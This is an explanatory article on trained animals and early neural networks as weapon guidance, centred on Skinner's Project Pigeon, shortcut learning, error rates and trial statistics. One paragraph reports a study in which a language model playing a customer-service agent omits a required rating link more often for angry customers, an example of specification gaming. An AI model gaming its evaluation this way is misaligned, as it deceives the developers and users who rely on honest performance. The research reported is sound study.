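# Trained animals and early neural networks as weapon guidance: what they show about learned targeting

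## What it means to train a weapon to recognize its target

In learned targeting, an animal or machine chooses or follows a target using a response it acquired from examples or rewards, rather than rules an engineer wrote. Armed forces tried it with animals first. During the Second World War, American researchers taught pigeons to steer a glide bomb in Project Pigeon, and the Soviet army trained dogs to run at tanks. The US Navy later worked with dolphins and sea lions. From about 1960, engineers also built machines that learned from sample photographs, forerunners of the image-recognition software that some drones now carry. Software or hardware that finds or classifies military objects in sensor data is usually called automatic target recognition, whether or not it involves learning.

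Anyone judging such a weapon needs to know what the animal or machine actually learned, how its trainers tested its reliability, and why commanders accepted or refused it. These questions need separate answers, because a recognizer may pass every test by using a rule its trainers never intended, and a commander may turn down a reliable system or field a poor one.

### Engineered homing and trained recognition

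A weapon can find its target without having learned anything. The Bat, a glide bomb that the US Navy used against Japanese ships, sent out radar pulses and steered by the echoes. NIST, the US standards institute whose wartime predecessor built the Bat, says about 2,600 were deployed. According to Smithsonian magazine, the radar homing device drove the autopilot's servo motors, which moved the elevons, hinged wing surfaces that controlled both roll and pitch. If a Bat turned left, an engineer could in principle trace the turn back from wing to motor to echo. Engineers could also predict its weaknesses from the design, because a device that homes on reflected radio waves will home on whatever reflects them well, a freighter as readily as a warship.

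Nobody could draw such a diagram for the three pigeons in the nose cone of another glide bomb, which NIST also helped to develop. Animal trainers use operant conditioning, which makes a behaviour more frequent by rewarding it. They get a response, but they cannot learn from the training alone which feature of the scene triggers it. A neural network is a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Its builders have much the same problem, because they can print out every weight and still not know what rule the network uses.

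So observers have to infer the criterion from behaviour, which can mislead them. The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the case, Hans was relying on his questioners' slight facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls, until researchers controlled for smell and found that they had been sniffing the paint. Its source is a colleague's recollection, which he confirmed by email in 2019, and it cites no published experiment.

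In both stories, the discovery came from removing one cue and keeping the rest. For cases where nobody has done that, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out for animals in 1903. They advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if something simpler adequately explains its performance.

### The wrong cue and the wrong measure

A shortcut is an incidental cue that appears with the target in training and that the learner uses instead of the target. Suppose a navy trains a recognizer to pick out patrol boats. In the training photographs, every patrol boat is moving and leaves a white wake, while every ferry and fishing boat is at anchor. The recognizer can score perfectly on these photographs by responding to wakes. If it does, then at sea it will miss a moored patrol boat and mistake a moving ferry for one.

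Holding back some of the photographs for a test would not expose the fault, because those photographs would contain the same wakes. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters changed the positions, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of additional pictures of the same kind could have distinguished between the rules.

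Researchers therefore need a generalization test, which uses examples that played no part in training and, ideally, were gathered under different conditions. Varying the position of the shapes exposed the reliance on location, and varying their size would rule out pixel-counting. But experimenters vary only the cues they have thought of. Larger datasets do not remove the difficulty either, according to Geirhos and colleagues, since systematic biases persist even in very large ones. The problem has also outlasted the small networks of earlier decades. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) finds such effects widespread in models that learn from unlabelled data, a technique used to train the general-purpose models on which developers now build many specialized ones.

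Specification gaming, a different fault, is behaviour that earns the reward or score as written without achieving what the designer wanted. Suppose the navy now has a reliable recognizer and trains a program to fly an attack drone in a simulator. The simulator awards one point for every second that the patrol boat stays in the centre of the drone's swivelling camera, because the designer assumed that a drone with its target centred would go on to hit it. The program may instead learn to circle the boat at a steady distance until the fuel runs out. The fault is in the scoring, since the program followed the right object throughout.

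Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, likewise trace such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so better learning can make a careless reward more dangerous. Researchers still test current language models for this fault. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as an action that developers or users did not intend but that scores highly under the evaluation. In one of its tests, a model plays a customer service agent told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The experimenters measure how much more often the model leaves out the link when the customer is angry.

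Writers on machine learning do not always separate the two faults, and Geirhos and colleagues count loopholes in a reward function among shortcuts. The difference matters for a weapon because the remedies differ. One way to tell the faults apart is to ask whether each label or reward was right for the example that received it. Every label on the patrol-boat photographs was right, and more varied photographs would have helped. From the first day of training, the circling drone collected points for something nobody wanted, and more varied simulations with the same scoring would award those points again. A tester would catch that fault by counting hits on the boat.

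A learner can still pick up the wrong goal when its rewards are correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained beside a partner that always took the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one just as capably and lost points. It had learned the wrong cue, as a network that sorts pictures can. The line between a faulty specification and this kind of failure is not perfectly sharp. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction but counts flawed training data, as well as flawed rewards, as a fault in the specification.

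### Missed targets and false alarms

Even a recognizer that has learned the right cue makes mistakes. Its missed-target rate is the share of real targets it fails to report, and its false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets it reports as targets. A buyer can learn little about either rate from a single "accuracy" figure, which combines the two.

Lowering the rate of misses usually raises the rate of false alarms, and vice versa. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* explains why using the example of a radiologist who examines scans for tumours. Each scan produces an internal response, which is stronger on average when a tumour is present but varies from one look to the next, so a healthy scan sometimes produces a stronger response than a diseased one. The radiologist answers "yes" when the response exceeds a criterion. A low criterion catches nearly every tumour but produces many false alarms,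 and raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The same holds for software that gives each scene a score. Suppose the scores for empty sea follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for patrol boats follow the same curve centered on 2. With the threshold at 1, the recognizer misses about 16 percent of the boats and raises an alarm on about 16 percent of the empty scenes. With the threshold at 0, it misses about 2 percent of the boats but raises an alarm on half of the empty scenes. Heeger's measure of how well the two cases can be told apart, written d′, is the separation of the curves divided by their spread, here 2. Reducing both errors at once requires a higher d′, which takes better information, for instance from a sharper sensor. If d′ rose to 4, a threshold halfway between the curves would hold both errors to about 2 percent.

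Operators also adjust the threshold in the field. Gasser and Thomas (2000), in *The Problem of Evaluating the Performance of Landmine Detection Systems*, note that deminers turn down the sensitivity of their metal detectors where they expect no mines with very low metal content. This reduces alarms from scrap but also lowers the chance of finding a mine.

### How many successes are enough

If a weapon fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, known as the upper 95 percent bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when p is small, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch,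 Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A hundred operations without a complication are still compatible with a risk of 3 percent.

A developer can run the calculation the other way, from the reliability that the customer wants to the length of the run.

| Reliability to be shown | Successes in a row needed, at 95% confidence | Estimate by the rule of three |
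|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 60 |
| 99% | 299 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

A weapon that failed one time in twenty would get through 58 trials without a failure 5.1 percent of the time and 59 trials 4.8 percent of the time, which is why the second row reads 59. These percentages are the chance that a bad weapon would pass the test, not the chance that a particular weapon is bad. People tend to guess too few trials. For a fault that occurs once in a hundred trials, 100 clean trials are a natural choice but give only about 63 percent confidence, according to the trade site Process Excellence Network.

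If one trial fails, demonstrating 95 percent reliability takes more than 90 trials instead of 59. Gasser and Thomas cite "16 out of 16 targets found" as typical of the results that developers of mine detectors quote. By the formula above, that result supports a detection rate of only about 83 percent at 95 percent confidence. To demonstrate the United Nations' clearance standard of 99.6 percent with 99.6 percent confidence, a detector would have to find 1,378 mines without missing one, a number that Gasser and Thomas call completely unrealistic. Gasser (2000), in *Technology for Humanitarian Landmine Clearance*, concludes that the detection rate alone provides nothing useful in trials of feasible size, and suggests that testers also record how far each signal stood above the background.

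The arithmetic applies only to the conditions sampled in the trials. The recognizer that responds to wakes could find 299 moving patrol boats in a row and still miss every moored one. If one in ten of the boats it meets in war is moored, it will miss at least a tenth of its targets, and this would not show up in the 299 successes because the trials included only moving boats. Similarly, fifty-nine runs against the same hull on the same afternoon share the same light, sea state and background, so they are closer to one independent trial than to fifty-nine.

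Realistic trial conditions are hard to stage. Gasser and Thomas observe that burying dummy mines for a trial means clearing or disturbing the vegetation that makes real mines hard to find, and that deminers are likely to act differently on ground they know to be safe. They also want any check on cleared land to use a method unrelated to the method used to clear it, so that both do not miss the same mine for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent units fail together.

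### Good error rates and unwilling operators

Operators may not rely on a system even when its error rates are low. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) describes an imaginary cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It detects 90 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so its missed-target rate is 10 percent and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent. A developer might accept those rates, but only 15 percent of the 590 alarms the operator sees are real.

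The false alarms result from the rarity of threats, not a fault in the scanner. Threats can be far rarer than in this example. One cleared area in Cambodia, which Gasser and Thomas visited in 1999, had held five mines and 20,015 metal fragments. Cazares warns that operators who face so many false alarms may respond late, ignore alarms or switch the system off. The proposed remedy is to use a second, better scanner to check every item that sets off the first. In the worked example, this cuts the alarms to 113, of which 88 are real, but the two scanners together miss 12 threats, compared with 10 for the first scanner alone.

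No second scanner can check a bomb's target in the last seconds of its fall, so a false alarm means an attack on the wrong object. Command acceptance, military authorities' decision to fund, field or rely on a system, therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of error as well as how often it occurs. It can also depend on rival projects, money, or whether senior officers can take the idea seriously.

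## How Project Pigeon trained birds to steer a glide bomb

The psychologist B. F. Skinner began Project Pigeon at the University of Minnesota in 1940 and ran it, with interruptions, until early 1944, when the US government declined to keep funding it. He first wanted a homing device for a missile that would shoot down bombers. Later in the war, he planned for the birds to steer a bomb dropped from an aircraft to a target on land or at sea. *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), Skinner's own account, gives the fullest description of the apparatus.

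Skinner's paper on the project is lively but contains few numbers. He thought his idea had been vindicated, and few published sources check his account. *Pigeon in a Box* (Fernandez and Lattal, 2025), a review of pigeons in behavioural research, notes that his first peer-reviewed paper on the birds appeared more than five years after he started using them in the project. Skinner also made demonstration films for officials, but Schultz-Figueroa (2023), in *Hitting the Books*, could find only one, a late version that promoted the Navy's revival of the work.

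Skinner chose pigeons because they were good at recognizing visual patterns, not because they could see better than a man. They were also probably cheaper and more compact than an electronic device for the same job and, in his words, "readily expendable".

### From a hoist to a projected image

In the first experiment, Skinner put a pigeon in a jacket and harnessed it to a block so that only its head and neck could move. Those movements controlled the motors of an electric hoist, which rose when the bird lifted its head, sank when the bird lowered it, and travelled sideways when the bird moved its head to the side. An experimenter pushed the apparatus across a room toward a bull's-eye with grain at its centre, and the bird had to steer to the grain to eat. MIT Technology Review's *Pigeon pilots* adds that the jacket was a sock with the toe cut out, and that Skinner taught the task by starting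 the bird near the bull's-eye and gradually moving the starting point back. The pigeon learned to reach any target within range of the hoist, from any starting position and during fairly rapid approaches.

Government scientists rejected the idea, and Skinner dropped it until the United States entered the war in December 1941. He and Keller Breland, then a graduate student, resumed work with a simpler way of steering. If the bomb rotated slowly on its axis as it fell, its left and right would point in every direction during each turn, so the bird would need to steer only from side to side. They lowered a harnessed pigeon toward a large revolving turntable, and contacts the bird made on the way down moved a target across the turntable. Pigeons soon learned to hit small model ships.

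Both machines relied on the bird's natural way of approaching something it wanted, which did not suit a bomb. A ship 100 feet to one side of the bomb's path is only about half a degree off course from 10,000 feet away and nearly six degrees off from 1,000 feet, so the error is hardest to see when there is the most time to correct it. Skinner found it difficult to make pigeons respond to such small displacements, and they started working "dangerously late in the descent".

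In 1942 the food company General Mills gave Skinner $5,000 and space in a Minneapolis flour mill, where his group redesigned the task. A lens now projected an image of the target onto a translucent plate, as in a camera obscura, and the bird earned grain by pecking at the image. The apparatus measured how far each peck fell from the centre and steered accordingly, so the bird no longer had to judge how far off course it was or correct for it.

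Two early rigs worked on this principle. In one, the plate formed the wide end of a cone that had a lens at its narrow end and swung on pivots. The bird's pecks kept the cone pointing at a target as the experimenters moved it. In the other, pecks tilted a translucent disk, which closed electrical contacts and drove motors that shifted a large field of cut-out ships and other objects below the bird. The field moved constantly, and the target would slide out of range unless the pigeon kept correcting. This was already a closed-loop test, in which the guidance signal steers the vehicle or simulator, so errors affect what the guide sees next.

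### How a peck became a steering order

In June 1943 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of America's wartime weapons research, gave General Mills a $25,000 contract to develop a homing device for the Pelican, a wing-steered glide bomb that no homing device had yet steered successfully. Security rules kept most of the bomb's requirements from Skinner's group. The group learned, however, that a simple on-off signal would no longer be enough, because the bomb needed an especially strong correction when it was badly off target.

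The General Mills engineers used air pressure to produce the new signal. A lens in the nose projected the image onto a translucent plate within reach of the pigeon, which sat in a pressure-sealed chamber. Four air valves rested against the plate's left, right, top and bottom edges, and each peck briefly jarred them open. The left and right valves let air into chambers on opposite sides of a tambour, a flexible diaphragm that moves when the pressure on its two sides differs. The top and bottom valves did the same for a second tambour. A cone on the outside of the missile used the passing airstream to draw the air out.

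While the bomb was on course, the image lay at the centre of the plate and the bird pecked there. All four valves admitted equal amounts of air, and both tambours stayed in neutral. If the bomb drifted by a very small angle, enough to move the image a quarter of an inch to one side, the pecks followed the image. The valve on one side then admitted more air than the valve opposite, and the first tambour moved out of neutral. This sent a correction signal to the servo, the powered mechanism that worked the wings. As the bomb came round, the image returned to the centre and the correction died away. A larger drift moved the tambour further and so signalled a stronger correction.

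The steering signal was rough because it arrived as a series of puffs, and the engineers had to decide how much to smooth it. A higher vacuum made the tambours respond faster but more erratically. The correction also wasn't strictly proportional to the error, because a pigeon that pecked near the edge of the plate struck a more glancing blow, which changed how much air the valves let in. Both problems caused trouble when government engineers examined the data.

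Later accounts often describe a different mechanism from the one Skinner reported. Smithsonian Magazine's *B.F. Skinner's Pigeon-Guided Rocket* (2011) describes cables that ran from a harness on each bird's head and steered the missile mechanically. NIST's *The Saga of the Bird-Brained Bombers* describes wartime pigeons with gold-tipped beaks and an electrically conducting screen, but Skinner places both in the Navy's revival of the project after the war. *Project Orcon*, a web page that reprints old press reports, describes a screen that tilted under off-centre pecks, much as the disk did in one of the early rigs. Skinner's account is more reliable because he worked on the device, and his paper includes a photograph of the three-bird unit with its valves and tubes.

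### Long runs for little food

A pigeon in a falling bomb would have to keep pecking whether or not any grain arrived, so Skinner made rewards scarce and unpredictable during training. On a variable-ratio schedule, the trainer rewards the bird after a number of correct responses that varies around a set average. With an average of 50, the bird might get grain after 12 pecks, then after 90, then after 45. A bird trained this way keeps going after 60 pecks without food because it is used to such gaps, whereas a bird that had always earned grain for every peck would face an obvious change as soon as the grain stopped.

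Skinner says birds trained on suitable reward schedules could track a target for minutes without a reward, longer than a missile could conceivably need. NIST puts the eventual rate at 10,000 pecks in 45 minutes, or nearly four a second. Skinner's group also studied how hungry to keep the birds, tried hemp seed as a treat, and rewarded forceful pecks until some pigeons struck hard enough to inflame the base of the beak. Fernandez and Lattal trace the discovery of shaping to this project. In shaping, a trainer builds up a new response by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it.

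To train pigeons in quantity, General Mills and Skinner's group built a unit that held four jacketed birds, each tilted at 45 degrees in front of its own eight-inch screen. Two light beams crossed at the point to be struck, and a peck counted as on target when it broke the beams and touched the screen. Each bird could see only a four-inch disk of the projected scene. The boxes moved slowly about the field so that the target appeared in all parts of this disk, and the trainers recorded where every reward had fallen to find weak areas. If the target had always appeared in the middle, a bird could have earned its grain just by pecking there. The network trained on stars and moons made this mistake with location.

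The pigeons learned to make fairly demanding discriminations. They followed various land and sea targets, ignored large patches representing clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and stayed with one target while another was in view. In a demonstration for visiting officials, one bird held the supposed missile on a particular street intersection in an aerial map of a city for five minutes, which would take about 1,100 pecks at the pecking rate NIST gives. The bird would have lost the target if it had paused for a second or two.

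The five minutes of pecking show that the bird was following something at the right place on the map, but it is harder to say which feature. The intersection's shape, brightness, size or position beside a darker block might have kept the pecks in place. Skinner's group began to investigate this by testing whether a response to one figure carried over to the same figure upside down, in other sizes and colours, or against other backgrounds. They also used carbon paper to record which part of a figure a bird struck. Skinner gives no results from the generalization tests, and he says that nobody ever properly exploited the carbon-paper method.

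The Pelican was to be tested on a stirrup-shaped pattern that bulldozers had cut into sandy soil near the New Jersey coast. Its white lines stood out against brown and green cover. The group photographed it in colour from various distances and angles, then checked the likeness by flying over the site with a portable camera obscura. A pigeon that pecked only at the whitest lines in view could have done well on all of those photographs. That shortcut would have been harmless on the test range, but over a town with a chalk road or a gravel pit, it might have steered the bomb into one of those instead. Skinner does not suggest that any bird worked this way, but he describes no test with the New Jersey target that would have ruled it out.

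How much a bird needed to generalize depended on its mission. Skinner planned to train special squads on particular targets from reconnaissance photographs. A bird that had memorized one factory would be useful as long as it could recognize that factory under different lighting. He also planned to train birds for classes of targets, such as ships at sea, and those birds would have to recognize ships they had never seen.

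Skinner kept 30 of the pigeons after the project ended. He reports that even after six years of inactivity, a bird would immediately and correctly strike its old target and keep striking for some time without reward. This is strong evidence of memory, but a retest on a familiar picture doesn't show how the birds would respond to new ones.

### What the tests covered

To simulate the discomforts of flight on the ground, the group exposed birds to extreme temperatures, changes in air pressure, raised carbon dioxide, prolonged vibration, pistol shots and acceleration in an improvised centrifuge. They could have deafened the birds to keep noise from distracting them, but found that ordinary exposure was enough to steady the birds' behaviour.

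Skinner reports no temperatures, accelerations or failure counts. A 2013 US Army article, *It's a bird! It's a plane!*, quotes a statement that there was not "a single washout" in a class of 64 birds, but doesn't identify the original report. Even if the statement is accurate, the failure rate could still be more than 4 percent, by the rule of three. The result would also describe how often pigeons fail training, not how often trained pigeons lose their target.

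The most telling test used a simulator that General Mills built to tilt and turn like the Pelican, as far as the engineers understood the Pelican's behaviour. With the nose unit attached, the pigeons had full control of the simulator as targets moved back and forth across the far wall of a room at set speeds and in set patterns. In December 1943 government observers watched three birds steer the simulator to follow a target around the room. Skinner says his group analysed the tracking quantitatively, but his paper contains none of the measurements. The only available figure comes from a demonstration the following year, when the birds kept the image within 3 degrees of the centre of the screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

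No pigeon ever flew in a Pelican, so the tests did not cover release from an aircraft or the glide itself. They also did not use the real wings and servo, or expose the birds to cold, vibration, acceleration and noise together. Skinner describes only separate exposures to these. In the simulator the target moved across a wall, but Skinner does not mention it growing larger. A real ship would do so in the last seconds before impact, and might fill the plate, leaving the bird to choose which part to peck. The training scenes were photographs and cut-outs, with patches for cloud, and Skinner describes no trial on a real ship seen through haze, smoke or glare. The device worked only by visible light, so there was no need to test it in darkness.

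Some of the scientists at the 1944 demonstration doubted, with good reason, that these conditions matched a glide bomb in flight. The simulator could show that pigeons were able to steer a machine that handled roughly like the Pelican. Whether they could steer the Pelican itself depended on details that the government had withheld from the simulator's designers.

### Three birds and a majority

Skinner's group had found it very hard to convince physical scientists that a pigeon was an orderly system, so they used three pigeons instead of one. The nose of the Pelican had room for all three, each with its own lens and plate, and Skinner thought their majority vote was "an excellent guarantee against momentary pauses and aberrations".

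Skinner also calls the combined output a "net signal", which may describe the hardware better. MIT Technology Review and NIST both say that two of the three birds had to agree before the bomb changed course. But Skinner describes tubes running from all the valves to manifolds that led to the controlling tambours, and air pooled this way would act more like an average. If two birds pecked at the centre and the third pecked three inches to the left, a vote would leave the bomb on course, while an average would make it correct for a one-inch error. An average does handle pauses well, because a bird that stops pecking contributes no air.

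The arithmetic is simplest for a true vote. Let p be the probability that one bird tracks the right target, and assume that the birds err independently of one another. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three may be the bird in error. The majority is right in both cases, so its reliability is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

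If each bird is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, and the failure rate falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. The benefit shrinks quickly as the birds become less accurate. It disappears when each bird is right half the time, and below that the vote does worse than a single bird. The 90 percent figure is an assumption. *Project Orcon* reports that 55.3 percent of runs succeeded in the Navy's later simulator tests, a rate that a three-bird vote would raise to about 58 percent.

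The assumption that the three pigeons would err independently is weaker. They would have learned from the same photographs, so if one had picked up a shortcut, the others probably had too. They would look at the same scene through the same cloud. They would also share a pressurized chamber, a pair of tambours and a servo, and a vote among the birds can't correct for a jammed servo. A few such common-cause failures undo most of what the vote gains.

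Suppose half of each bird's 10 percent failure rate comes from a shared cause. All three birds then fail together 5 percent of the time, and the vote can't help. In the other 95 percent, each bird must fail independently at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent, to bring its total to 10 percent. By the formula, two or more birds will fail together in about 0.8 percent of those cases. The total failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 percent, and the reliability is 0.942.

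| Birds voting | Reliability if all failures are independent | Reliability if half of each bird's failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.942 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.950 |

Skinner mentions a seven-bird unit as a later possibility. If the birds failed independently, the four extra pigeons would cut the failure rate to about a tenth of the three-bird rate. With the shared cause, they would hardly help, because it limits reliability to 0.95 however many birds are used.

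A tester could almost certainly have found out which column applied by recording each bird separately over a hundred simulator runs. If birds that each succeed on 90 percent of runs fail independently, all three should fail together once in a thousand runs. With the shared cause, they would do so about once in twenty. Skinner reports no count of joint failures, and observers who saw only the combined signal following a target could not have made one.

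### Punishing the dissenting bird

The group later worked out a further rule for disagreements. When a bomb fell toward two ships, the three pigeons might not all steer for the same one. At least two would always choose the same ship, so the system could punish the third, which Skinner says would immediately shift to the majority's ship. When all three were steering for one ship, the system punished any bird that turned away in the same way. Skinner does not say what the punishment was.

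Majority rule is a sensible solution if both ships are enemy ships, because either is an acceptable target and the birds only need to settle on one. If the air from all three birds were pooled without this rule, two birds on one ship and one on the other would steer the bomb toward open water, a third of the way from the first ship to the second. The rule depends on there being only two ships, because over a convoy the three birds could each choose a different one, leaving no majority.

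Punishing the dissenting bird does harm when one of the objects is not a target. Suppose two birds start pecking at a bright patch of foam while the third stays on the ship. The majority is now wrong, with or without punishment. If nobody punishes the third bird, it keeps pecking at the ship, and the majority is right again as soon as either of the others returns to it. Under Skinner's rule, the third bird is punished and moves to the foam. Any bird that then goes back to the ship is punished as the new dissenter, so an error that might have lasted a second can last until impact.

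If the rule were used throughout training, it could also change what the pigeons learn. A bird avoids punishment by agreeing with its neighbours, and three birds can do that by pecking at any conspicuous object that attracts them all. The rule therefore allows specification gaming, because it enforces agreement when the designer wants accuracy. The birds' mistakes would be more likely to coincide, whereas the figure of 0.972 assumes that they err independently. When three separately trained pigeons peck at the same spot, their agreement is some evidence that the target is there, but testers would lose that evidence if the birds had learned not to dissent, since they would agree whether or not the target was there.

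### A flock that read medical images

About seventy years later, a laboratory pooled the answers of pigeons that did not influence one another. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained birds to sort pictures of breast tissue into benign and malignant. A pigeon pecked at a picture on a touchscreen several times, then chose between a blue and a yellow button. A correct choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same picture reappeared until the bird chose correctly.

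The tissue-picture experiment separated memory from generalization in a way that Skinner's published account does not. At each of three magnifications, the experimenters divided 48 pictures into two sets, each with 12 benign and 12 malignant. Half the birds trained on one set and half on the other, and each group then faced the set it had not seen. The experimenters rewarded every answer to a new picture, right or wrong, so that the birds could not learn from the test. Four birds that trained on full-colour pictures went from chance to 85 percent correct in 15 days. On the first day of testing, they scored 87 percent on familiar pictures and 85 percent on new ones.

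The malignant samples tended to be darker and have more contrast, which the birds could have used as a shortcut. The experimenters therefore trained four more pigeons on single-hue pictures with brightness and contrast evened out by hand. These birds learned their training pictures just as well but classified only about 70 percent of new ones correctly. Colour and brightness had evidently helped, but the birds could do a fair part of the task from texture and form alone.

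After the four birds in the single-hue group had trained on all 48 of their pictures, Levenson and colleagues combined their answers into a "flock score", the number of birds that judged a picture malignant. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5. The individual birds scored 0.85, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.73, and the flock scored 0.99. The paper's discussion reports the flock's result as 99 percent accuracy, which is a different quantity, and the result came from pictures the birds had already trained on.

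Even so, it shows how much pooling helps when errors are independent. If four birds with those individual scores erred independently, and as often on benign pictures as on malignant ones, their flock score would be about 0.96. The actual score was slightly higher, so their mistakes cannot have overlapped much. In the tissue experiments, however, a few pictures misled the birds consistently, and pooling cannot correct a mistake that most of the birds make. One of these pictures showed a benign sample so densely packed with cells that it resembled a tumour.

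The birds did worse with mammograms. Four pigeons learned to detect microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can accompany cancer. Over the last four days of testing, they scored 84 percent on familiar images and 72 percent on new ones. Another four had to tell malignant from benign masses, a task on which a panel of radiologists had scored about 80 percent. After 80 days of training, two of these birds scored near 80 percent on their training images and the other two near 60 percent. In testing, the four averaged 71 percent on familiar images on the first day and 74 percent over the next four days. On new images they averaged 50 percent and then 44 percent, which showed that they had memorized the masses without learning anything that helped with new ones.

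A majority vote would not have improved these birds' accuracy, since the formula gives 50 percent for birds that are each right 50 percent of the time and 41 percent for birds that are right 44 percent of the time. Yet the two better pigeons would have looked promising on their training images. Skinner's plan for birds that could attack ships in general required them to recognize new ships, just as the tissue birds classified new slides correctly, but he describes no trial that tested his pigeons on ships held back from training.

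## Why the pigeon system was refused, and what the Navy's later tests found

Between 1940 and early 1944, the government rejected the pigeon project repeatedly and funded it once. In Skinner's account, officials asked about the steering signal, and some doubted that a pigeon could produce a dependable one. None of them asked whether a pigeon could recognize a ship it had never seen.

### From the first rejection to the final hearing

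Skinner showed the hoist experiment of 1940 to John Tate, a physicist and dean at Minnesota, who brought it to R. C. Tolman, one of the scientists then organizing defence research. Tolman replied that the idea "did not warrant further development at the time". After the United States entered the war, two psychologists working in Washington sought support for the turntable version. Tolman, by then at the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), refused again, partly because the country had no guidable missile. Commander Luis de Florez of the Navy suggested connecting the pigeon to the automatic pilot of a small plane full of explosives instead. But he too declined to support the project, because he had other commitments and had recently backed one or two long shots that failed.

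General Mills became involved by accident. In the summer of 1942, a young man Skinner remembers only as Victor was looking for an animal psychologist to endorse his plan to have dogs steer anti-submarine torpedoes. He pitched the plan to companies in Minneapolis, citing Skinner's pigeons as support. They all rejected the dogs, but General Mills asked to hear more about the pigeons.

Skinner's group won a hearing in Washington in February 1943 with a new film and a favourable report from a government observer. They argued that pigeons could respond to patterns, and that an enemy could not jam a device that used only visible light. More observers came to Minneapolis, and two weeks after they left, officials asked how many pigeons there were in the United States and how accurately a pigeon struck a point on a plate. The OSRD awarded the contract in June.

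When the OSRD's observers returned in December 1943, they watched the simulator and reviewed the tracking data. They asked about the compromise between a quick signal and a smooth one. Skinner's group had guessed wrong about the best vacuum setting when collecting the data. In January 1944 the OSRD refused to extend the contract. The group asked it to reconsider, and took new measurements to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where specialists were working on the Pelican's controls. Two days later about a dozen senior scientists heard the case. The OSRD rejected the appeal soon afterwards, on the ground that the project would delay others with "more immediate promise of combat application".

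Published dates for the end of the project range from December 1943 (Schultz-Figueroa) to the end of the war. Skinner puts the final letter about a year and a half before Hiroshima, or around February 1944, and MIT Technology Review also places the last presentation in early 1944. The web page *Project Orcon* quotes the same letter but gives October 8, 1944, which was a Sunday and only ten months before Hiroshima. An answer in History Stack Exchange's *How "successful" were WWII pigeon-guided missiles* (2019) may explain the October date. The Pelican programme ended on September 18, 1944, and the pigeon project supposedly followed in October, which could be when somebody closed the file on a project the OSRD had already refused. According to a 1959 article in Naval Research Reviews, a Navy research magazine, the war ended before anyone could turn the proposals into a weapon. The article does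 not mention the refusal. Skinner's date is the most likely, since he was at the hearing and his sequence of events is consistent.

### The phase-lag objection

At MIT, the scientist responsible for predicting the pigeon signal's usefulness told Skinner's group that their data were inconsistent. According to his equations, the device could not have produced the signals they reported. At the hearing, he predicted that the signal would make the missile "hunt" wildly and lose the target.

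Hunting is a fault of any steering loop whose corrections arrive late. Here each correction had to pass through the bird, the valves and the servo before the wings moved. This delay puts the corrections out of step with the side-to-side swings of the bomb's nose. The mismatch is called phase lag, and for a fixed delay it equals 360 degrees times the delay in seconds times the number of full swings per second. Suppose the nose swings left and right once every two seconds, and each correction takes effect one second late. The lag is then 360 × 1 × 0.5 = 180 degrees, so a push to the right, ordered when the nose was too far left, arrives when it is too far right. If the push is strong enough, each swing is wider than the last.

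Skinner replied that his group had traced the inconsistency to glancing pecks near the edge of the plate, which a distorting lens could correct. He also pointed out that the prediction should have applied to the closed-loop simulator, which had not hunted. A scientist who had seen the simulator under good control confirmed this at the hearing.

Both sides could have been right. In the simplest model of a steering loop, the bomb turns K degrees per second for each degree of error τ seconds earlier. Its swings die away if K × τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is more. If K is 2.5, the birds and valves take 0.3 seconds, and the simulator takes another 0.2 seconds to respond, then K × τ is 1.25 and the simulator settles on its target. If the real Pelican took 0.5 seconds to respond, K × τ would be 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 with the same birds and the same signal, and the bomb's swings would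 grow. Weakening the corrections could fix this, but the bomb would then follow a moving ship more slowly.

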